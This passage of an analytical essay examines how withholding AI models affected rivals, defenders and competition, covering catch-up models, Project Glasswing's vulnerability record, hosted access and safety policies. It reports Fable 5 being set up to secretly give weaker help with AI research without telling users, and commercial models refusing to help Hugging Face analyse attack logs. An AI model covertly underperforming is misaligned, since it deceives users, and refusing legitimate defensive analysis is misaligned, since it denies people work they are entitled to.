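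Secrecy hindered the rivals with the most staff least. Meta could write its own training code, while EleutherAI relied mostly on part-time volunteers and lost months. Cottier doubts that OpenAI's refusal to publish the weights slowed the development of better models at all. He thinks access to chips and skilled engineers would have limited those projects even if the weights had been public much sooner. The weights mainly let people study and adapt an existing model.

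Keeping a trained model secret is a stronger form of withholding. Cottier estimates that OpenAI did this for four months with GPT-3 and DeepMind for nine months with Gopher. Each figure is the time between the end of training and publication, minus about three months for writing the paper. He gives no uncertainty range for either, but the Gopher figure is more certain because DeepMind disclosed when it finished training.

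Cottier thinks it likely that both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models. His own numbers allow a rough check for GPT-3. Suppose a rival would have needed *a* extra months to get there without the paper, and the developer holds the paper back for *d* months. The rival then loses at most the smaller of the two:

delay ≤ min(a, d)

With *d* at four months and *a* anywhere from 1 to 18, OpenAI's silence delayed Google and DeepMind by at most one to four months. This delay is modest but longer than the two weeks that Cottier thinks Meta lost because it didn't have the code.

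Unannounced work is also hard to keep secret. Cottier notes that a journalist seems to have described DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. If Reuters is right, rumours of the first Claude led OpenAI to release ChatGPT about four months earlier than planned, although Anthropic had announced nothing.

### How long a leader could stand still

A developer considering holding back will want to know how long it can do so before it loses its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) measures this with the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop improving before the follower drew level. The calendar lag, which is how many months behind the follower is, doesn't measure this.

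Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and moves at half the leader's speed. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to cover what the leader did in six, so the catch-up time is twice the calendar lag.

Gan also arrives at 12 months from a lag of six, but for a different reason. The follower in Gan's model keeps pace with the leader, mostly by learning from it. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed,

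catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of that learning to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lag becomes a 12-month catch-up time if u is about 3.9 and δ about 13%. The follower then owes 80% of its progress to the leader.

If real followers depended on leaders that heavily, secrecy would be very effective. By the same formula, halving what the follower learns from the leader would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, and ending it altogether would lengthen it to nearly 30. But Gan did not measure the 80% share. Gan calculated it from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With an eight-month lag and the same catch-up time, the share falls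 to 58%. The example explains how secrecy could slow a rival, but it is not evidence that secrecy has done so.

Gan's other main result is that a lead gets less secure during a pause, even if the follower pauses too. Both sides keep installing chips, so a follower that secretly resumed work would progress faster than before. In the main example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start.

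These figures apply to a leader that stops improving its models, but developers that withhold a model seldom stop. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given selected users access to a stronger model, Mythos 5. Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but there is no sign that doing so ended its technical lead.

### Whom the delay holds back

Withholding a model, if it slows others at all, may slow defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Commey models three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency, who can look for a substitute; opportunistic attackers, who will mostly use whatever is easy to get; and defenders spread across many organisations. Each group has a rate at which its members get a substitute by building, stealing, buying or downloading one. In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for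 defenders, so sophisticated attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

The people who gain from an immediate release are those who would otherwise still be without the capability. After *t* years, their share of a group with rate λ is

e^(−λt)

After one year at the baseline rates, an immediate release would help 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders. The result depends entirely on which group finds substitutes faster. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, a release would help 82% of attackers and only 22% of defenders.

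That comparison leaves out the opportunists, who have few other routes to the capability. Almost all of them would gain from a release, which is the best argument for withholding in Commey's model. Commey tested four policies on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, selected access followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raised the share for permanent control to 32.3%, so these percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than real conditions.

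Hugging Face had the problem that Commey describes while investigating the July 2026 break-in. Its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused, apparently because the logs contained real attack commands. These safeguards delayed the analysis, which the team then completed with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

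### The odds of a useful head start

A defender-first window is meant to avoid this by giving selected defenders the model early. It works only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

where *m* is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, *s* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and *t* is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The second part reduces this because the window does close.

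Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, so *t* is 63/365, or 0.173. Commey's baseline for *m* is 2.5 a year, so defenders need about five months on average. If *s* is 3 a year, attackers need four months on average, a little less than the 143 days that passed before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The first factor, m/(m + s), is then 0.455 and the second is 0.613, so P is about 28%.

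Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Defenders' rate (m) | Attackers' rate (s) | Window | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 63 days | 28% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 (Commey's baseline) | 63 days | 33% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 63 days | 35% |
| 5 | 3 | 63 days | 47% |
| 2.5 | 3 | No end | 45% |

Attackers hardly affect the result when the window is this short. Even if they never found a substitute, the chance would rise only to 35%, because most defenders would still be working when the window closed. Doubling the defenders' speed helps slightly more than keeping the window open forever.

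All of these inputs are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into protection. The formula describes one typical defender and leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected organisations. The choice of 63 days is debatable because Fable 5 diverts many hacking requests to a weaker model, so part of the window stayed open after 9 June.

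### What defenders fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the selected organisations, produced the most detailed public record of how defenders have used such a window. On 22 May 2026, 45 days into the programme, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Such partners control their own code and can repair it without waiting for anyone else.

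Open-source maintainers patched flaws more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was left. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Many already had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic added that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slow cases if it covers only flaws already patched.

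That early record suggests a lower value for *m* than Commey's 2.5. If defenders fix 14% of flaws in 45 days, their rate is about 1.2 a year, and the chance of protection within the 63-day window falls from 28% to about 15%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only recently, which makes it too low, and because a patch protects nobody until users install it, which makes it too high.

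Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has found in open-source software. These are its totals for flaws of every severity, the earlier ones as Anthropic published them that May and as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted them to a security mailing list, and the later ones from the dashboard itself (Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November):

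| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes against nearly 38,000 findings. Only 15 of those fixes came in the two months after early September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and marked 1,668 more as duplicates. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else finds the flaw first. Flaws that others find would have come to light without Glasswing, so they should not count towards its effect.

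Both totals for fixes are accurate. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, though according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* it includes any patch released after a report, so it may include some that maintainers would have made anyway. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its own product.

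VulnCheck divides the fixes by all 38,000 findings, which makes maintainers look worse than they are, since nobody had told them about most of those findings. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, or 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to check findings. The fairer figure is 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, which is still low after seven months.

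The dashboard also understates Glasswing's effect in one way and overstates it in another. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. These could be most of the total, since *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. The dashboard also includes findings from other Claude models and some from as early as November 2025, so not all 629 patches can be attributed to withholding Mythos Preview.

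Some repairs didn't need a withheld model. By 22 May, business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. The customers were fixing their own code, which is faster, so the comparison is little evidence of which model is better. But it suggests that the supply of people able to make repairs mattered more than early access to the best model.

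VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. It doesn't show how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April.

In October Anthropic began offering maintainers scans on request, with the option of receiving unchecked findings. Unchecked findings reach maintainers faster but leave them more of the checking to do. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Curl gets so many reports from all sources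 that since 26 October it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public. Would-be attackers can now read those reports as soon as curl's maintainers can.

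## Whether withholding changed the shape of competition

Even if withholding a model slows no rival, it can change who leads, how companies sell their models and who decides to compete. Google probably lost its best chance to launch the first popular chatbot by holding back LaMDA, and Anthropic may have lost a smaller chance with the first Claude. Neither loss determined who would lead later, since by 2025 outside observers again counted Google's models among the best, and by July 2026 Anthropic was reporting higher sales than OpenAI. The effect on newcomers is clearer, because volunteers founded EleutherAI to build open versions of models OpenAI had withheld. Rivals' releases have sometimes led a developer to stop withholding a model, though the timing makes this look more common than the evidence supports.

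### Google after LaMDA

In December 2022 Google executives responded to ChatGPT by issuing a "Code Red" to focus on AI, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. But the same month Jeff Dean told staff that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

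The caution ended on 21 March 2023, when Google opened a chatbot called Bard to the public, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) described Bard as Google's response to ChatGPT. Bard first ran on LaMDA, which Google had announced 22 months earlier. Fortune (2023) reported in early April that Google had already replaced LaMDA with a larger model, PaLM.

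Google still trailed in chatbot users two years later. In an interview with Sundar Pichai published by The Singju Post, the interviewer cited court testimony that in March 2025 ChatGPT had 600 million monthly users, Meta AI had 500 million and Gemini, Bard's successor, had 350 million. Pichai replied that the most widely used AI product might be Google's search engine, which now writes summaries above its results. PPC Land puts the audience for those summaries at 1.5 billion, so Google still reached many people who might use a chatbot.

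Pichai gave his own explanation for the delay on a podcast in April 2026. According to PPC Land, he said that Google "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT - it was LaMDA". He added that the internal version he saw was more toxic and that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher bar for releasing anything. This account is flattering to Google because it attributes the delay to high standards. Sergey Brin's admission of neglect is less flattering, and a founder would be unlikely to make it unless he believed it.

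Two facts suggest that Google did not lose its lead simply by withholding LaMDA. First, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page almost four months before ChatGPT was released, and Character.AI opened more than two months before ChatGPT, but neither took the market, so being first was not enough. Second, Google did not catch up when it released LaMDA as Bard. According to Pichai, outsiders began to see Google as a leader again only with Gemini 2.5, in 2025.

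Product design and organisation explain more of this. OpenAI had a chatbot that people wanted to keep using, while Google had to reorganise before it could build one as good. Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and Pichai was still discussing the reorganisation in a May 2026 interview covered by PPC Land (2026). But these explanations overlap with withholding. A company that keeps its chatbot private can't learn from how millions of people use it, and Google also lost the two engineers who most wanted to release its chatbot.

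Google therefore probably gave up an early lead in chatbots by withholding LaMDA, though a 2021 launch might have failed as BlenderBot 3 did. Any resulting loss of technical position lasted no more than two or three years.

### Anthropic after the first Claude

Dario Amodei has called the decision to hold back the first Claude "very commercially expensive", according to NDTV, and Perrigo wrote in 2024 that it had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Neither of them gives a calculation. The company's later revenue makes a permanent loss hard to find:

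| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion |

The last figure comes from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the others come from *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). Both draw on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

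At the end of July 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, ahead of OpenAI's latest reported rate, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026). The lead is smaller than it looks because, as Epoch AI points out, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when customers buy through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

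Anthropic gave up the consumer market and has not regained it. But that market turned out to be worth less than people assumed in 2023. According to Forlini, OpenAI's finance chief told investors in August 2026 that the company now earned more from businesses than from consumers. The investors Forlini interviewed still thought OpenAI's consumer brand could bring higher profit margins, and ChatGPT had 100,000 advertisers by October, so it is not yet known how much Anthropic will have lost in the end.

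Anthropic also probably could not have won those consumers. In the summer of 2022 it had roughly 50 employees, and even in 2026, with far more money, it ran short of computing power. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes developers returning to OpenAI for GPT-5.5 because demand for Claude Opus 4.6 had led to worse performance and tighter usage limits. A popular free chatbot would have put the same strain on a much smaller company.

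The delay helped Anthropic's reputation in AI safety, where Perrigo found that many people saw it as proof that the company put safety before money. A profile in Fortune argues under the heading "Safety leads to sales" that businesses want the results of Anthropic's safety research. Nobody knows how many customers chose Claude for that reason.

Withholding Mythos Preview had even less effect on sales. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $30 billion that April, so the rate more than doubled in under four months. For most of that time, the public had either no access to a Mythos-class model or access only to the restricted Fable 5. Growth then slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to several causes, including unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and a safety rule that Anthropic would store business customers' data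 for 30 days when they used Fable 5. On this reading, the precautions attached to Fable 5 cost Anthropic more than the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

Holding back the first Claude probably reduced Anthropic's chance of leading the consumer market, though that chance was already small. It did not stop the company from leading elsewhere.

### Selling access without the weights

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, which was unusual because researchers were used to downloading language models. Latent Space records that OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence three months later. Microsoft was then the only outside company with access to the model itself, while everyone else could only send it requests.

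AI21 Labs sold Jurassic-1 the same way in 2021, as did OpenAI with DALL-E 2 in 2022. Midjourney and ElevenLabs only ever offered their products this way, and ChatGPT, Claude and Bard followed the same approach. In late 2022, Latent Space wrote that everyone understood from OpenAI's example what the AI economy would look like. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the index that Mozilla uses were closed and the next four were open.

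OpenAI may deserve less credit, or blame, for the spread of hosted access than the sequence of events implies. Software companies had been selling access over the internet for years before GPT-3, and few customers owned machines that could run a model of that size. A developer that publishes its weights also lets other firms sell the same model, as seven did on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3. Training cost millions and later billions of dollars, so most companies would have chosen hosted access for commercial reasons even if nobody had worried about misuse. GPT-3 was an early demonstration that hosted access could work, and it gave other companies a respectable reason to adopt it.

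Hosted access gave developers new ways to withhold capabilities. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic first set up Fable 5 to give weaker help with building advanced AI without telling the user. Developers were furious, and Anthropic quickly changed the system to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to notify the user either way. The article still objects to the restriction, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's. A developer that sells hosted access can decide what its competitors may do with the product, which it could not do with downloaded weights, and can present the decision as a matter of safety.

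Hosted access does not keep everyone out. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. Because the weights stayed on servers, the group could use the model but did not get a copy.

AI companies also no longer have to choose between selling access to a model and publishing its weights; Moonshot does both. Vercel runs a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. InfoQ's *海外开源模型重新提速* (2026) cites Vercel figures showing that open-weight models handled 56% of the text on that service in August 2026, up from less than 10% the previous December. The customers using those models were mostly renting them on someone else's server, much as GPT-3's first users did, but they could switch suppliers and keep the same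 model.

Revenue is distributed differently from use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the market in leading models. In late 2025, every other company devoted to developing models, including the Chinese laboratories and Mistral, was taking in less than $1 billion a year. So selling hosted access while keeping the weights private remains the way to earn money from a leading model, even though models offered this way no longer process most of the text on at least one large service.

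Developers published less about their methods while their products became easier to use. The release of ChatGPT led Google to open its own chatbot to the public, but also to restrict what its researchers could publish about the work behind it. Some researchers first heard of the restrictions when Dean announced them at a quarterly meeting. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* quotes an employee at that meeting as saying that OpenAI "was beating us at our own game". A former researcher said that getting a paper approved could take repeated reviews by senior staff.

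### Groups that formed to open what others had closed

EleutherAI is the best evidence that keeping models closed leads open competitors to form. The group formed in July 2020, within weeks of OpenAI offering GPT-3 to selected users. Latent Space calls it "the truly open alternative to OpenAI". In January 2021, EleutherAI published the Pile, 800 gigabytes of text for training language models.

The founders may have been responding to excitement about GPT-3 as much as to OpenAI's withholding of the weights, because the group formed in July 2020, the same month that early users' demonstrations made the model famous. But if OpenAI had published the weights, there would have been nothing to replicate. Microsoft's exclusive licence cannot have been the cause, because it came two months after the group formed.

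Stability AI is a weaker case. It paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion, but academics and the company Runway developed the method. Some of the same researchers had published a forerunner in December 2020, a month before OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, so they did not need a closed model to prompt their work. The waiting list for DALL-E 2 did leave many people with nothing to use in the summer of 2022, and those people then improved Stable Diffusion for free.

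Latent Space describes how quickly outsiders adapted Dreambooth, a method Google researchers had published for teaching an image generator a new subject from a few photographs. The outsiders had a version running on Stable Diffusion in 12 days, and over the next 25 days they cut the memory it needed by 79%. The two programmers who did most of that work had no connection with the Dreambooth team or with each other's employers. Latent Space credits such volunteers with putting Stable Diffusion well ahead of Midjourney and DALL-E 2 in attention and applications, although it was released after both.

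Some people also thought Stable Diffusion's reception persuaded OpenAI to publish Whisper, its speech-recognition model, under a permissive licence that September. This is speculation, as Latent Space acknowledges. A program that turns speech into text also posed less risk.

The open-weight companies of 2025 and 2026 had more mixed reasons. The American start-up Reflection, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, at first worked on programming agents. According to InfoQ, its founders assumed that Western companies would keep publishing strong models it could build on. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open V3 model, which made the gap left by closed Western models obvious. When no Western company published a comparable one, Reflection decided to train its own.

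Olson (2026), in *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race*, notes that Nvidia backs Reflection and has its own interest in doing so, since it does better with many customers for its chips than with a few very large ones. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, adds that the company already had deals with several US government agencies. Beam, announced on 5 October 2026, scored 44.4 on a programming test, about level with GLM-5.2 (44.0), from the previous generation of Chinese models, but well below the newer Chinese model Kimi K3 (68.0).

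Capelouto (2026), in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, observed that several other Western companies released open models that same week. 胡 (2026), in *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈”*, counts more than ten open models of over ten billion weights in October alone. He argues that Chinese companies started this trend by showing that open models could compete with closed ones, and quotes Mistral's founder, Arthur Mensch, as saying after DeepSeek's success that AI had closed for a while and was opening again. 胡 wrote for a Chinese state newspaper, which has every reason to credit China, but some of his evidence is specific. The American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling 2 Small partly on reasoning text from Kimi K3, and the design of the French model Le Chonk draws on DeepSeek's.

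In 2020, EleutherAI's volunteers were building an open model because nobody would give them one. By 2026, companies were building open models largely from other open models, and competing with them. The first open groups formed in response to closed models, but for later groups closed models were part of the background, along with national rivalry and the business of selling chips.

### When a rival's release comes first

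Developers have often opened access to a withheld model soon after a rival released something similar. These are the intervals, with the best evidence on whether the rival caused the opening:

| Withheld model | Rival's release | Time until the developer opened access | Evidence for or against a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, as Bard | ChatGPT | 111 days | For: the "Code Red" at Google |
| First Claude | ChatGPT | About 3½ months | For: Amodei's own account |
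| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion | 37 days | Against: OpenAI was already admitting people quickly |
| Sora | Kling | 186 days | Against: slow for a reaction |
| GPT-4o's image output | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 days | Against: little time to prepare a launch |

Claude is the strongest case because the person who made the decision has explained it. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic waited, "someone else did", and the company then concluded that the arms race had begun and it could release its own model. Anthropic had held back to avoid starting a race, so its decision to release once one had begun followed from the same policy.

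It is nearly as clear that ChatGPT prompted Google to release Bard when it did. Google had shown LaMDA to small groups through its AI Test Kitchen app before ChatGPT existed, so some wider release might have come anyway, but nothing suggests it would have come by March 2023.

OpenAI began inviting a million people from the DALL-E 2 waiting list a month before anyone could download Stable Diffusion, so the end of the list was not simply a reaction to that release. At that pace the list would soon have ended anyway, though Stable Diffusion may have brought the end forward by some weeks.

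The more general trouble with arguing from sequence is that rivals release things all the time. If their launches come at random, on average once every *g* days, the chance that at least one falls within the *w* days before any given date is

1 − e^(−w/g)

At least five competing video models (Kling, Dream Machine, Gen-3 Alpha, Kling 1.5 and HunyuanVideo) came out in the 298 days between OpenAI first showing Sora and putting it on sale, or one every 60 days on average. At that rate, even a launch date picked at random would have had a 63% chance of falling within two months after a rival's launch. Falling costs can also make a developer that is withholding a capability and its rivals ready to launch at about the same time, without either responding to the other.

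A developer's dated plan is better evidence of why it released something than the order of events, and the two can conflict. For example, DeepMind promised early on to release AlphaFold 3's code, which suggests that the release was not a response to rivals matching the model.

### GPT-5.5, Mythos and vetted access

OpenAI's and Anthropic's release choices in April 2026 were less different than they seemed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days later, but kept less restricted use of the model for security professionals it had vetted. It had begun checking the identity of such users for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, before Anthropic announced Mythos. In June Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement, releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected users.

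OpenAI's release did not clearly lead Anthropic to give up its restraint. Anthropic had said it would offer models of this class to all customers once it finished the safeguards. GPT-5.5 may have sped this up, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Anthropic's example also did not lead OpenAI to vet its users.

The Anthropic and OpenAI camps have criticised each other, though not always by name. On 2 June, when Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, it warned that competitors might release similar models without safety measures within six to 12 months, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. OpenAI had by then been selling GPT-5.5 with safeguards for almost six weeks, so the warning fits open-weight developers better than it fits OpenAI. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball, who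 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September, called Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research "shockingly hostile". He objected to the secrecy of those limits, not to the decision to restrict Mythos.

By September OpenAI had become the more cautious of the two companies, reversing their earlier positions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Meanwhile Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, released updated models that interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often. Some users would also see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Both companies were preparing to sell shares and had to convince investors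 and governments at the same time.

This looks more like two companies adjusting the same controls than like restraint spreading or collapsing. Each company tightened or loosened them depending on how capable its newest model was and how strongly customers objected. Anthropic was also still withholding models outright. In August it had no plan to release a system it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, though the company was not slowing development generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

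### Copying rules and copying sacrifices

Restraint has spread most visibly through written policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI took three months to publish a comparable policy, and Google DeepMind took eight. Both may have been following Anthropic's example, but the British government had also asked leading developers to set out their safety policies for a summit that November, so they would have needed to write something anyway.

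A policy costs a developer little until it forbids something profitable. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Perrigo that such commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". In February 2026, Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said Anthropic's safety work made it harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). Hardly any leading developer has copied the more expensive 2022 decision to keep a finished chatbot off the market while nobody else was selling one.

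Amodei has compared that decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Applied to two AI companies, it requires

T > R > P > S

where T is what a company gets by releasing while its rival waits, R is what each gets if both wait, P is what each gets if both release, and S is what a company gets by waiting alone.

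The first Claude gives some support to the last step. Anthropic waited alone and, in Amodei's opinion, lost the consumer lead, though its later revenue suggests that S was not disastrous. The middle step, that companies would rather both wait than both release, is the doubtful one. On commercial grounds alone, it is hard to believe of firms earning tens of billions of dollars from what they released. If P is larger than R for them, they are not in a dilemma, because releasing suits them, and any harm falls on other people. An agreement between companies would then be fragile without a government to enforce it.

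Anthropic no longer proposes to wait while its rivals continue. On 4 June 2026 it published a report arguing that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development, but Tech Trenches notes that the company would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in Anthropic's prospectus. He also reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself, which gives its future shareholders a strong reason to oppose any pause that the others don't join.
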